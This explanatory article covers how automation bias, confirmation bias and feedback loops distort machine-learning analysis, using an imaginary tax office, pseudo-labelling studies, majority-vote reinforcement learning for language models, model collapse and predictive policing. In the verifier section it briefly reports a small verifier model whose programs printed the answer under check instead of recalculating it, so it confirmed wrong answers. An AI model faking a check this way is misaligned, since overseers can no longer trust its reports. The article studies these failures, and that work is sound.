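# Automation bias and confirmation bias in machine-learning analysis of large datasets

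## Confirmation bias, automation bias and how a machine-learning analysis works

Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek, read or remember evidence in ways that favour what one already believes. Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated system's output over other evidence, so that people follow its errors or fail to notice them. Psychologists first described both in settings unrelated to large datasets. The two now occur together in ordinary office work because many organisations use machine learning, a family of methods in which software derives patterns from past examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Such a system sorts or scores more records than anyone could read, and staff check only a small part of the results.

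### Scoring a million tax returns

An imaginary tax office receives a million returns a year and wants to find the fraudulent ones. Its training data are old returns that auditors examined, each labelled "fraud" or "honest" according to the auditor's conclusion. A learning program adjusts the numbers inside a model until the model's outputs match those labels as closely as possible. The office then runs the model on this year's returns, giving each a score between 0 and 1. A high score means that the return resembles old returns labelled "fraud", but nobody has yet investigated the taxpayer.

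The staff have time to check 5,000 returns, so the office sets a threshold score that 5,000 returns will exceed. Each return above the threshold goes to a human reviewer, who reads the file and decides whether to open a case. At the end of the year, the office adds the reviewers' verdicts to the training data and runs the learning program again, a step called retraining.

Suppose that 10,000 of the million returns are in fact fraudulent, and that 3,000 of those score above the threshold.

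| | Fraudulent | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above the threshold | 3,000 | 2,000 | 5,000 |
| Below the threshold | 7,000 | 988,000 | 995,000 |

The 2,000 honest returns above the threshold are false positives, and the 7,000 fraudulent returns below it are false negatives. The model is still very useful, because its list of 5,000 returns contains 3,000 frauds, while 5,000 returns drawn at random would contain about 50. But the table requires ground truth, meaning correct answers from a source that does not depend on the model, and a real office does not have that. It has only its reviewers' verdicts on the returns above the threshold and no information about those below it.

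### Confirmation bias in people

The best-known illustration of confirmation bias is a puzzle about three numbers. In *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, Wason (1960) told 29 psychology undergraduates that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a simple rule. He asked them to discover it by writing down other sets of three numbers, with a reason for each, and after every set he told them whether it fitted. They were to announce a rule only when they felt highly confident. The rule was "any three numbers in increasing order".

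Many students began with a narrower rule, such as "numbers going up in twos", and tested it with sets like 8, 10, 12 and 20, 22, 24. Every set of that kind is also in increasing order, so the answer was always yes, just as it would have been if the student's rule had been right. A useful test has to break the student's rule and still get a yes, as 1, 17, 23 does. A set such as 6, 4, 2 doesn't help, because it gets a no under either rule.

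Six of the 29 students gave the right rule at their first announcement, 22 gave a wrong one, and one never announced a rule. The six who were right had tried eight sets on average before they felt sure, compared with 3.7 for the 22 who were wrong, and were far more likely to try sets that conflicted with the reasons they had written down before. After Wason rejected a rule, the next set the student wrote still fitted that rule in more than half of the cases, and three students announced the same rule again in different words, apparently believing it was new.

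None of these students had anything to gain from a rule about even numbers. Wason considered whether they had assumed that only one rule could fit 2, 4, 6. The later announcements give some support to that explanation, since ten of the 13 students who made exactly one wrong announcement got the rule right on their next attempt. Those ten had erred through a habit of testing, which they changed once someone who knew the answer told them they were wrong. Outside the laboratory there is usually nobody to do this, as Wason noted: "In real life there is no authority to pronounce judgement on inferences".

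In the puzzle, testing cases that fit the guess fails to expose the error because the students' guess lies wholly inside the true rule, so every case they test gets a "yes". If the true rule had been narrower than the guess, such tests would soon have produced a "no". The tax office can get into the same position in a different way, because it gathers evidence only on cases the model has already flagged.

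### Automation bias

Research on automation bias began in aircraft cockpits, which manufacturers had automated largely to reduce human error. In *Electronic Checklists*, Mosier, Palmer and Degani (1992) compared how crews handled a simulated engine shutdown with two kinds of electronic checklist and with the traditional paper one. Later writers describe an engine fire in which the automated checklist wrongly advised the pilots to shut down the engine that was not burning. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) reports that 75% of the pilots complied although other cockpit indicators contradicted the advice, compared with 25% of those with a paper checklist. *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), from the trade publication Aviation Today, gives the same percentages but applies the 75% to crews instead of pilots, so the figures are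 better evidence that the automated checklist led to more errors than of the exact error rate.

Mosier and colleagues concluded that a checklist discourages a crew from gathering information if it encourages them to rely on the engine state it displays rather than on the engine's own instruments. This conclusion applies beyond computers. The researchers saw the same danger in asking crews to perform the steps from memory, which also lets crews skip checking the engine.

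The standard definition followed in 1998, when Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias*, traced the errors to "the use of automated cues as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking". A heuristic is a mental short cut. More recent definitions keep this central idea but apply it more widely. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, apply the term to artificial intelligence, and to organisations as well as individuals.

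Aviation Today describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the alerting system displayed a false engine-fire message. Virtually all the pilots shut down an engine, even though the experimenters had reminded them beforehand that five other indicators of fire were available. They then stated on a questionnaire that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. Mosier (2009), in *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world*, recounts that some pilots in these simulation studies "remembered" several indicators confirming the fire, none of which had been present, and used them to justify the shutdown. This is confirmation bias in memory, supporting a belief that came from an automated message.

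Researchers divide the resulting mistakes into two kinds. A commission error is acting on a wrong automated output, as the pilots did when they shut down a sound engine. An omission error is missing a problem because the system did not flag it. Jovchevski and colleagues give the example of a pilot on autopilot who fails to correct a drift in altitude because no alert sounds, even though the altimeter reading clearly differs from the flight plan. In the tax office, a reviewer makes a commission error by opening a case against an honest taxpayer because the score was high. A clerk processing a refund makes an omission error if they see that the wages on the return do not match the employer's figures but let it pass because the return carries no flag.

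In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka measured both kinds of error in 80 students using a simple flight simulator. Half had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses, while the other half had only the gauges and a map. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave a wrong instruction for another six. The students with the aid knew that it was fallible and that the gauges and map were always accurate, but they missed an average of 41% of the unannounced events and followed 65% of the wrong instructions. The students without the aid missed only 3% of the same unannounced events.

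Students with the aid underestimated its accuracy, putting it at about 82% when it was 94%, which suggests that their errors did not come simply from blind faith in it. They also did better overall than students without it, with 88.7 correct responses out of 100 against 83.7, because the aid helped on the many events it handled correctly. A tax office that counted only the total money it recovered would see a similar gain and could easily overlook the new errors that came with it.

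Competing work adds to the problem. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) describes complacency, a lapse in monitoring that occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. Reviewers with many other cases work under these conditions. Complacency affects experts as well as beginners, and simple practice does not remove it.

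Jovchevski and colleagues point out that a wrong decision after a wrong output counts as automation bias only if the person had contrary evidence within reach. A pilot who follows a bad instruction, for example, shows the bias only if visible instrument readings contradicted it. The researchers also distinguish a weak form, in which people do not consult the evidence, from a strong form, in which people know of it and follow the system anyway. A tax reviewer who leaves the taxpayer's bank statements unopened shows the weak form. One who reads them, sees that they explain the odd figures, and still opens a case shows the strong form. If the office gives the reviewer only a name and a score, the reviewer has no evidence to neglect, and whoever designed the job is at fault.

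### How a model's errors return as evidence

Machine-learning researchers also use "confirmation bias" as a technical term for models, by analogy, although a model has no beliefs to defend. It means that a model becomes more confident in its own errors because its outputs are fed back to it as training data or as rewards, the numerical signals from which some systems learn. A wrong score that is not fed back to the model is an ordinary error, however serious its effects on the taxpayer.

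The guess that Wason's students made determined which sets of numbers they tried, and so which answers they could get. Similarly, the model's scores in the tax office determine which returns anybody examines, and so which verdicts can enter the next round of training. A student could have tried 1, 17, 23 at any moment, but a learning program can't make a comparable choice unless its designers build in that option. It fits whatever labels it receives, and the fitting doesn't distinguish labels that came from ground truth from those that derive from the model's own earlier output.

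An error about restaurants can travel around the whole circuit. Suppose that some years ago a group of auditors gave restaurants special attention. They recorded more fraud there, partly because they looked harder and partly because they treated careless bookkeeping as fraud. The error is in the labels before any model exists. The learning program then correctly finds that restaurants and fraud labels go together in the training data, and the model gives restaurants high scores.

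The office applies the threshold to those scores to select returns for review. Restaurants fill a large part of the 5,000 places, and returns from other trades go unreviewed. Even if reviewers judged every file perfectly, the office would still find fraud mainly where it searches, so its decisions about where to search would feed back into the data.

A reviewer then opens a restaurant's file, which has a score of 0.93 at the top. This is the best chance to catch the error, because the file holds receipts and bank records that are independent of the model. It is also the stage where the two human biases do harm. Through automation bias, the reviewer may accept the score without reading far, which is a commission error. Through confirmation bias, the reviewer may read everything but expect fraud, and so treat a missing receipt as concealment when they would have put it down to poor record-keeping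 in an unscored file.

The reviewers' verdicts become labels for retraining the model. If reviewers wrongly uphold 500 of the 2,000 false positives, the office's records will show 3,500 frauds among 5,000 checked returns, a success rate of 70% when the true rate is 60%. The 500 mistakes enter the training data as confirmed frauds, and retraining raises the scores of similar returns the next year. If the office also trains on pseudo-labels, which the model assigns to returns that nobody has examined, the model's errors enter the training data without any human review. Managers who compare the model's flags with the reviewers' verdicts will find good agreement, but part of that agreement comes from the model's influence on the reviewers.

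A large dataset makes all of this harder to notice. With 500 returns, a reviewer could read every one, so the scores would affect only the order of reading, and the reviewer would still find the frauds that the model had scored low. At half an hour each, a million returns would take 500,000 hours, roughly a year's work for 300 people, while the 5,000 above the threshold take 2,500 hours. So 99.5% of the returns go unread, and staff see fraud only in the returns that the model selected. Small spot checks can mislead too. The 7,000 missed frauds are spread among 995,000 returns, about one in 142, so a reviewer who pulled 100 unflagged returns at random would have about an even chance of finding no fraud.

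## Models trained on labels they produced themselves

The imaginary tax office has reviewers' verdicts on only 5,000 of its million returns, so it has good reason to let its model label the rest. This is self-training. The loop closes inside the computer, before any decision in the world has affected the data:

1. The learning program trains a model on the labelled cases.
2. The model gives each unlabelled case a probability for every possible label.
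3. The program keeps the cases where one label has a high probability, and records that label as the case's pseudo-label.
4. The program trains the model again on the true labels and the pseudo-labels together, then goes back to step 2.

Self-training often helps. If the labelled frauds all involve invented suppliers, the model may recognise an unlabelled return with an invented supplier that also has suspiciously round figures. After retraining, it can use round figures as a clue too. But errors spread in the same way. The filter in step 3 offers little protection because it measures only the model's confidence, so it lets through errors the model is confident about.

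### Why a confident error grows

Training works by reducing a number called the loss, which measures how far the model's predictions are from the labels. The usual loss for pseudo-labels is the cross-entropy:

loss = −Σ ỹ(c) · log p(c), summed over all cases and all classes c

Here p(c) is the probability the model gives to class c, such as "fraud", and ỹ(c) is 1 if the case is labelled c and 0 otherwise. The formula treats all labels the same way, although ỹ comes from a person for cases labelled by hand and from the model's own earlier prediction for the rest.

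Suppose the model gives an honest restaurant's return a 0.9 probability of fraud, and the program records "fraud" as the pseudo-label. The loss on this return is −log 0.9, or about 0.11, and training reduces it by moving the probability closer to 1. With the true label, "honest", the loss would have been −log 0.1, or about 2.30, and training would have lowered the probability. The push on the model's raw score equals the gap between the probability and the label, which is 1 for fraud and 0 for honest. The pseudo-label therefore produces an upward push of 0.1 instead of the downward push of 0.9 that the true label would have produced.

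A push of 0.1 is small, but it recurs on every pass through the data. It also affects the scores of other returns, because the model uses the same parameters to score them all. Another honest restaurant with a score of 0.7 may rise above the cut-off and receive a wrong pseudo-label in the next round.

Some programs use soft pseudo-labels, which record the model's probabilities (0.9 and 0.1) instead of a single class. A soft label starts out equal to the model's prediction, so it does not push the prediction in either direction until the prediction changes. However, designers often add a second term to the loss that favours decisive predictions, which again pushes the model towards the class it already considers more likely.

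### Images with few labels

Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019) studied this form of confirmation bias in image classifiers in *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*. Their simplest illustration is a standard toy problem called "two moons", in which a network has to separate 1,000 points that form two interlocking crescents. Only four points in each crescent have true labels. With plain pseudo-labelling, the network made a crude first guess from those eight points, labelled the other points by that guess, and then fitted those labels. The the resulting boundary was a straight line that cut across both crescents.

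Their main tests used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as cats and lorries. They gave the network true labels for 500 or 4,000 of the photographs and let it label the rest. They then tried two remedies.

The first remedy, mixup, blends pairs of training examples and their labels. For example, it might combine 70% of an image labelled "cat" with 30% of one labelled "lorry", and train the network to answer 70% "cat" and 30% "lorry". This discourages extreme confidence, including in wrong labels.

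The second remedy guarantees a minimum number of true labels in each batch, the small group of examples the program processes at once. With 500 true labels and batches of 100, an average batch held only one image with a true label, so training mostly fitted the program to the pseudo-labels. Arazo and colleagues raised the minimum to 16 by showing the same labelled images more often.

| Share of validation images misclassified (%) | 500 true labels | 4,000 true labels |
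|---|---|---|
| Plain pseudo-labelling | 52.44 | 11.40 |
| With at least 16 true labels per batch | 35.08 | 10.90 |
| With mixup | 32.10 | 7.16 |
| With both | 13.68 | 6.90 |

The remedies matter most where true labels are scarce. With 500 labels, neither remedy was enough alone, but together they removed about three-quarters of the errors. The network's confidence on images it misclassified rose sharply during plain pseudo-labelling, and both remedies reduced it.

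Pseudo-labels still made the network much more accurate. With further adjustments, Arazo and colleagues reduced the error on new images to 8.80% using pseudo-labels and 500 true labels, while the same network trained only on those 500 labels, with mixup, had an error of 37.60%. The remedies worked less well on a different network design, which still had an error of 29.50% with both remedies because it fitted the wrong pseudo-labels without properly learning the true labels. That design needed other adjustments as well.

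The image collections in these experiments held equal numbers of each class, and the training included a term that pushed the network to predict every class equally often. If the tax office used that term with two classes, "fraud" and "honest", the model would be pushed towards calling half of all taxpayers fraudulent. The office would instead have to set the term using the real rate of fraud, which it does not know.

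### Rewarding a language model for agreeing with itself

The same idea now appears in the training of language models, the systems behind chatbots. In reinforcement learning, a program samples several answers from the model, gives each one a reward, and adjusts the model so that the rewarded answers become more likely. For mathematics, the reward normally comes from an answer key. *TTRL* (2025) introduced test-time reinforcement learning, which replaces the key with a vote. The model answers the same question many times, typically 64, and the most frequent answer becomes the pseudo-label. Each answer y then earns

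r(y) = 1 if y equals the majority answer, and 0 otherwise.

The name refers to training on the test questions themselves, without their answers. This training raised the score of a small mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, from 32.7% to 73.0% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

The reward is sound when the majority is right. Suppose instead that the model answers a question eight times, and that five answers share the same mistake while three are correct. The five wrong answers earn 1 and the three correct ones earn 0. The usual training method then compares each reward with the others in the group, by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation:

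- The mean reward is 5/8, or 0.625.
- The standard deviation is √(0.625 × 0.375), or about 0.484.
- Each wrong answer scores (1 − 0.625) / 0.484, or about +0.77.
- Each correct answer scores (0 − 0.625) / 0.484, or about −1.29.

The update makes the wrong answer more likely and the correct one less likely. The next time the model trains on this question, the wrong answer may get six of the eight votes, and the time after that, seven. If it gets all eight, every reward equals the mean, so the scores are all zero and the question no longer gives the model any signal to change its answer.

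Dividing by the standard deviation makes weak majorities more influential. Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *What If Consensus Lies?*, show that a rewarded answer scores √((1 − f)/f), where f is the share of answers that agree with the majority. If five of eight answers agree, the score is 0.77. If only two agree and the other six all differ, it is 1.73, so each rewarded answer is reinforced most when the vote is least reliable. With an answer key, this would be useful because rare correct answers would be reinforced more. Yu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Signal Amplification in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, removed the division for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. Its accuracy rose from 15.8% to 20.6% on the 2024 AIME, a hard school mathematics examination, and from 73.0% to 75.0% on MATH-500.

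Taking more samples does not always correct a wrong majority vote. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates two ways a vote can go wrong. The sample may be unrepresentative, which more sampling corrects, or the model may favour a wrong answer, in which case more sampling makes that answer more likely to win. If a question has two possible answers and the model gives the right one three times in eight, the vote is wrong about 78% of the time with nine samples and about 98% with 65.

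### How often the majority is wrong

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, found that before any such training, the majority answer of the model Qwen3-4B-Base was wrong on about a quarter of MATH-500 problems. It was wrong on 66 (49%) of the 134 problems in the hardest category. Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, likewise found that majority answers were wrong much more often on harder mathematics tests than on easier ones.

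*TRUER* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead measured the accuracy of the rewards towards the end of training. For one small model, 74.8% of rewards were correct on a set of 40 competition problems and 61.4% on the harder AIME. These figures overstate the accuracy of the majority vote, because when the majority is wrong, any other wrong answer still receives a 0, which counts as a correct reward. In the paper's audit of another model on MATH-500, most of the reward errors were wrong answers that had received a 1.

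*Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) tracked three models' performance on each problem during training with such rewards. Performance worsened on 21.6% of problems overall, and only 0.7% went from unsolved to solved. Much of the improvement came from models more consistently solving problems they could already solve.

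The share of MATH-500 problems that got worse was 53.8% for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, 13.8% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 0.8% for Qwen3-4B, whose majority answers were mostly correct from the start. Even for the Llama model, average accuracy did not fall, because gains on other problems outweighed the losses. The losses were therefore not visible in the average alone.

Lin and colleagues also found that the correct answer takes time to disappear. Among the Llama model's MATH-500 problems that ended badly, the correct answer won about 58% of the early votes and almost none in the last third of training. While the majority answer to a problem was still changing from step to step, 41.1% of samples were correct, compared with only 3.3% once it stopped changing. Their remedy detects when the majority stops changing, which requires no answer key, and weakens or skips updates on the problems at risk.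 For the Llama model, it cut the share of degraded problems from 60.2% to 28.0%.

In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) also found that methods that reward a model for agreeing with itself or being confident all sharpen preferences the model already has. Accuracy rises at first and later falls, and when it starts to fall depends mainly on how well the model's initial confidence matches its correctness.

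### Checking the vote against outside evidence

The simplest fix is to withhold the reward when the vote is close. Yan and colleagues reward the leading answer only if it has at least 37.5% of the votes and leads the next by more than 12.5 percentage points. With 32 samples per question, this raised the accuracy of the model Qwen2.5-3B on the 2025 AIME from 2.6% to 8.4%. But it would still reward the wrong answer in the eight-sample case, where that answer has 62.5% of the votes and leads by 25 points, because a rule based only on votes cannot detect when a clear majority is wrong.

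Liao and colleagues supplement the vote with an outside check. A second language model, the verifier, turns each proposed solution into a short computer program that recalculates the answer. An answer that matches the program's result counts as several votes, five in their best setting. In the eight-sample case, confirming just one of the three correct answers would give the correct side 5 + 1 + 1 = 7 votes against five, provided that none of the wrong answers passed the check. The method beat plain voting in all 15 of their comparisons across models and tests, and raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's score on the AIME from 15.8% to 20.8%.

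The gain was larger on logic puzzles about knights who always tell the truth and knaves who always lie. Plain voting lowered a model's accuracy on these puzzles from 52.1% to 48.6%, while voting with a logic checker raised it to 78.5%.

The results depend heavily on the quality of the check. In the main experiments, the verifier judged only about 73% of solutions correctly, and discarding every unconfirmed answer worked less well than giving confirmed ones extra weight. A very small verifier reduced average accuracy to 14.3%, from 15.7% with no verifier. It had been instructed not to assume that the reasoning was correct, but some of its programs, which ran outside the model, calculated nothing and printed the answer from the solution they were supposed to check. These programs confirmed whatever answer they received, including wrong ones.

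Shen and colleagues instead train a corrector on a limited set of questions with known answers, giving extra weight to wrong majority answers and correct minority answers. They then freeze the corrector, so that later votes cannot alter it, and apply it to new questions. The corrector checks the most common answer first and, if it rejects that, the second most common. If it rejects both, no answer receives a reward.

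On 92,160 stored answers, the corrector reduced the number of reward errors from 5,100 to 3,365. It removed 73.1% of the rewards for wrong answers but withheld more rewards from right ones. Accuracy improved in all nine combinations of model, corrector and test, but in most it remained lower than with training on the real answer key. On the set of 40 competition problems, for example, a small model reached 56.1% with plain voting, 59.4% with the corrector and 64.6% with the key. A small corrector that had not been trained on known answers did worse than plain voting on the AIME, so that training was essential.

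### Why wrong votes often do little harm

In October 2026, Wilson and colleagues offered an explanation for why the method works even though the majority is often wrong on hard problems. Each training step adds up the adjustments from a whole batch of problems, 256 in their runs, and applies the total to the model's parameters, which it uses for every problem. In their measurements, a problem's own adjustment accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem. A wrong label therefore hardly affects its own problem, and becomes harmful only if the errors from many wrong labels add up.

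Each adjustment can be pictured as an arrow. If B arrows have a typical length s and an average alignment ρ, which is 0 for unrelated directions and 1 for identical ones, the length of their total is

s · √(B · (1 + (B − 1)ρ)).

When 256 adjustments have nothing in common, most of the movement cancels out, and their total is only 16 times as large as a single adjustment. The adjustments from true answers had an alignment of about 0.022 on problems where the majority was right, which is enough to make the total about 41 times as large. The errors from majority voting had an alignment of 0.0004 or less, about the same as for random rewards, so the correct signal grows faster than the errors as the batch gets larger.

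Wilson and colleagues then tested whether the number of errors or their pattern matters more. They reversed some of the true rewards for a set of answers and compared the resulting update with the one from the true rewards. On the scale they used, 1 means the two updates point in the same direction, 0 means they are unrelated, and a negative number means they point in opposing directions.

| How the rewards differ from the truth | Share of wrong rewards | Direction compared with true rewards |
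|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | 7.5% | 1.00 |
| Reversed at random | 20.4% | 1.01 |
| Reversed by a shared rule | 20.4% | 0.29 |
| Reversed by a shared rule | 31.4% | −0.13 |

The shared rule marked the longest correct answers as wrong and the shortest wrong answers as right. With the same number of errors, random reversals made no measurable difference to the direction, while the rule removed most of the useful signal. (The value above 1 is a sampling error in the estimate.)

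The model also improved on problems it had not trained on. Of the 66 hardest problems with a wrong majority answer, 13 had a correct one after 20 training steps, about three times as many as fresh sampling alone would produce. Training with the answer key still worked better, raising the share of MATH-500 problems with a correct majority from 74.7% to 84.5%, compared with 77.2% for training by vote. The runs were short and used a single model, from a family known to improve even with rewards unrelated to correctness. The errors from successive steps also built up slightly faster than chance would predict.

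These findings conflict less with the critical ones than they first appear to. Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base, and Lin and colleagues found very little damage on MATH-500 in a model of the same family and size. The most serious damage was in a weaker model.

The training conditions also differed. Wilson and colleagues trained on a large collection of problems and tested the model on others, whereas the critics mostly trained repeatedly on the test questions themselves. Liao and colleagues, for example, went through the AIME questions 80 times, so a wrong majority answer could be reinforced many times. Shen and colleagues used only ten questions per update on their harder tests. Wilson and colleagues estimated that the shared signal starts to dominate at around 40 or 50 questions, but that estimate comes from a different model, so the comparison is rough.

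Repetition does not always harm the model as a whole. He and colleagues found that training on small datasets avoided a general collapse even when every initial majority was wrong. This probably means that a model can settle on wrong answers to a few questions while keeping its ability on others. Someone who wants a better model could accept that, but it would be a problem for anyone who needs the answers to those questions.

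The tax office is closer to the harmful case. Its model mislabels honest restaurants because the old auditors treated careless bookkeeping as fraud. These wrong pseudo-labels share a cause, so they all push the model in the same direction, much like the rule about length. Adding more returns would not cancel the errors, because they grow as fast as the correct signal. The office would learn more from checking whether its wrong labels cluster in one trade or region than from the overall error rate, but it needs ground truth on at least some returns to do that.

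### Model collapse

In self-training, the cases are normally original and only the labels come from the model. A generative model, which produces text or images, can supply the cases too. If each new model's training data includes output from the previous one, quality can decline with each generation. *Preventing Model Collapse via Contraction-Conditioned Neural Filters* (2025) defines this decline, called model collapse, as a progressive loss of performance and diversity. Rare material tends to disappear first. If a type of document makes up one in 1,000 of the originals, a sample of 1,000 has about a 37% chance of containing none, and a model trained on that sample has no example of it to learn from. Imperfect training adds further errors in every generation. According to *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026), collapse is inevitable when models train only on synthetic data,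 and usually appears within a few generations when too little new real data is added.

The main reply is that developers need not train models this way, because they can keep the original human data and add synthetic data to it. *SynthSentry* (2026) lists this among the remedies that work. The theoretical results are more divided. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) describes proofs that training remains stable if the first model is accurate enough and the share of real data stays high. It also describes a result in which collapse persists despite mixing, and an argument that accumulating data only delays it. In an experiment in *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026), generators of the type used for images still drifted steadily away from the original distribution when they received only 10% fresh data in each round.

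Keeping the human data limits the decline, but someone has to know which data are human. *SynthSentry* points out that the known remedies assume a developer who controls the training loop, knows which model produced the synthetic data, or holds correct labels. An organisation that trains on its own archive can meet the first condition if it marks machine-written summaries and scores as such when it stores them. An organisation that buys a large collection of web text may meet none of them.

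## Decisions that determine which data are collected

A model can distort its future training data even when its outputs aren't used as labels, as they are in self-training. It can do this by influencing decisions that determine which data are collected, such as whom to check, whom to hire or where to send a patrol. In the imaginary tax office, for example, the reviewers' verdicts cover only the returns that the model flagged.

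### Outcomes that nobody sees

The selective labels problem arises when an earlier decision determines which cases have a known outcome. The term comes from Lakkaraju and colleagues, whose 2017 paper *The Selective Labels Problem* uses the example of bail. A court can find out whether a defendant misses a hearing only if the judge releases them.

| Decision | Outcome known for | Error that leaves no trace |
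|---|---|---|
| Fraud checks | Returns that reviewers open | A fraudulent return with a low score |
| Lending | Applicants who receive a loan | A refused applicant who would have repaid |
| Hiring | People the firm employs | A rejected candidate who would have done well |

The gap in the data makes a model hard to test. The tax office can learn what share of its flags were correct, but not what share of all frauds the model caught.

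D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls meeting the same obstacle while advising a company that made very small loans. The company had repayment records only for loans that its loan officers had approved. It could therefore estimate how many bad loans the model would avoid, but not what would happen if it lent to people the officers had refused. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites research showing that tests on approved applicants systematically misstate a credit model's accuracy and fairness for everyone who applies.

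The gap also determines which mistakes retraining can correct. A lender whose model underestimates the risk of lending to florists will lend to them, see some default, and retrain on those defaults. If the model overestimates the risk, the lender refuses florists and gets no new data about them, so the error stays. In the tax office, a score that is too high for a trade leads to reviews that can correct it, provided the reviewers judge well, while a trade whose score is too low goes unreviewed and its score uncorrected.

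*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) constructs an extreme case in which every loan applicant would repay. Nine in ten applicants belong to a common type and one in ten to a rare type. The model has one adjustable number, θ, which raises the predicted chance of repayment for the rare type and lowers it equally for the common type. If the lender had everyone's outcomes, training would set θ to zero and the model would treat both types alike. But a lender who starts with any θ above zero approves only the rare type, sees all of them repay, and retrains θ to the highest value allowed. The model then gives 90% of applicants its worst possible score, although none of them would default. A more flexible model could score the two types separately, but it would still have no data on the type the lender refuses.

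### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Selective labels hide outcomes, and forecasts can also change them. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) named this effect in machine learning. In its example, a bank predicts that an applicant is likely to default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) gives the example of house-price forecasts that influence prices. A forecast can also make the predicted outcome less likely. If police send a patrol because a burglary is predicted, the patrol may deter the burglar, and the prediction will look wrong even though it helped prevent the crime.

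This effect depends on the decision that follows a prediction, and a forecast that nobody sees or acts on changes nothing. The survey *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) is therefore too broad in holding that the effect occurs whenever a prediction concerns people.

Ordinary machine learning assumes that cases come from a fixed distribution. Perdomo and colleagues instead write D(θ) for the distribution of cases and outcomes that results from using a model with parameters θ. The model's performative risk is its average loss on the data it brings about:

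PR(θ) = average of loss(z; θ) over cases z drawn from D(θ).

Because the data depend on the model's parameters, θ, fitting the model to the data also changes the data. The usual response is to retrain repeatedly on the newest data. A model is performatively stable if retraining it on the data that result from its use produces the same model.

In a simple version of the bank example, the true default rate is 10% plus half the predicted rate, because a higher forecast leads to a higher interest rate. If the bank first predicts 10%, 15% of borrowers default. If it retrains the model to predict 15%, 17.5% default, then 18.75% after the next retraining, and the rate approaches 20%. At 20%, the forecast matches the outcome and retraining no longer changes it. An inspector who compared predictions with defaults would find no error, even though half of the defaults would result from the higher interest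 rates caused by the forecasts.

Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining settles like this if the loss function is well behaved and the data respond weakly enough to changes in the model. If each extra point of predicted risk had added more than one point of real risk, the bank's forecasts would have kept climbing. A stable model is not necessarily the best one, because a different model might lead to data that are easier to predict.

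### Five kinds of feedback loop

*A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) reviews 24 papers and sorts feedback loops by what the decision in each loop changes.

| Loop | What the decision changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who takes part | Non-native speakers give up a voice assistant that misunderstands them |
| Individual | The person | News recommendations shift a reader's political opinion |
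| Feature | The recorded facts about the person | A borrower repays a loan, and their credit score rises |
| Machine-learning model | Which cases enter the training data | An employer learns about the skills only of people it hired |
| Outcome | The result that the model predicts | A high interest rate pushes a borrower into default |

Selective labels create the model loop, and the bank's interest rates create an outcome loop. One application can contain several loops, and Pagan and colleagues show how lending can involve all five. People may also respond deliberately. In one model that Pagan and colleagues discuss, inspectors can't visit every site, and violations increase at the sites they don't inspect. If a tax office never reviewed builders, fraud among builders could increase in the same way.

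Feedback loops can correct a bias as well as worsen it. Pagan and colleagues simulated a recommender system that initially underestimated one group's interest in an item by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. The system kept recording what people clicked on, which gave it accurate new data about the group, and the underestimate disappeared. In another simulation, users who received no recommendation left the platform and newcomers tended to resemble those who had stayed, so the less interested group shrank from 504 of 1,000 users to 89.

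### Two districts and one patrol

The clearest mathematical analysis of the model loop concerns predictive policing, in which software uses past incidents to decide where to send patrols. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) reduces the problem to one officer and two districts. The officer discovers a crime with probability a on a day in district A and with probability b on a day in district B. The software sends the officer to A with probability x, where x is A's share of all past discoveries.

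Mathematicians call this an urn model. Each past discovery of a crime is a ball, red for district A or black for district B. The software draws a ball, sends the officer to the matching district and puts the ball back. If the officer discovers a crime, the software adds another ball of the same colour.

With n balls in the urn, two events can change the share:

- A discovery in A has probability xa and raises x by (1 − x)/(n + 1).
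- A discovery in B has probability (1 − x)b and lowers x by x/(n + 1).

The expected change in x is therefore

[xa(1 − x) − (1 − x)bx] / (n + 1) = x(1 − x)(a − b) / (n + 1).

If a is larger than b, this is positive for every x between 0 and 1, so A's share of the patrols rises until A receives all of them, however small the difference between a and b. With rates of 11% and 10%, patrols allocated in proportion to crime would spend 52.4% of their time in A, but Ensign and colleagues proved that the share tends to 100%.

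If the rates are equal, the expected change is zero and the result depends on early luck. If each district starts with one discovery, every long-run split is equally likely. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar result from a 2022 simulation by Chapman and colleagues, in which crime was scattered at random over a map. Hotspots formed only when patrol findings fed back into the forecasts.

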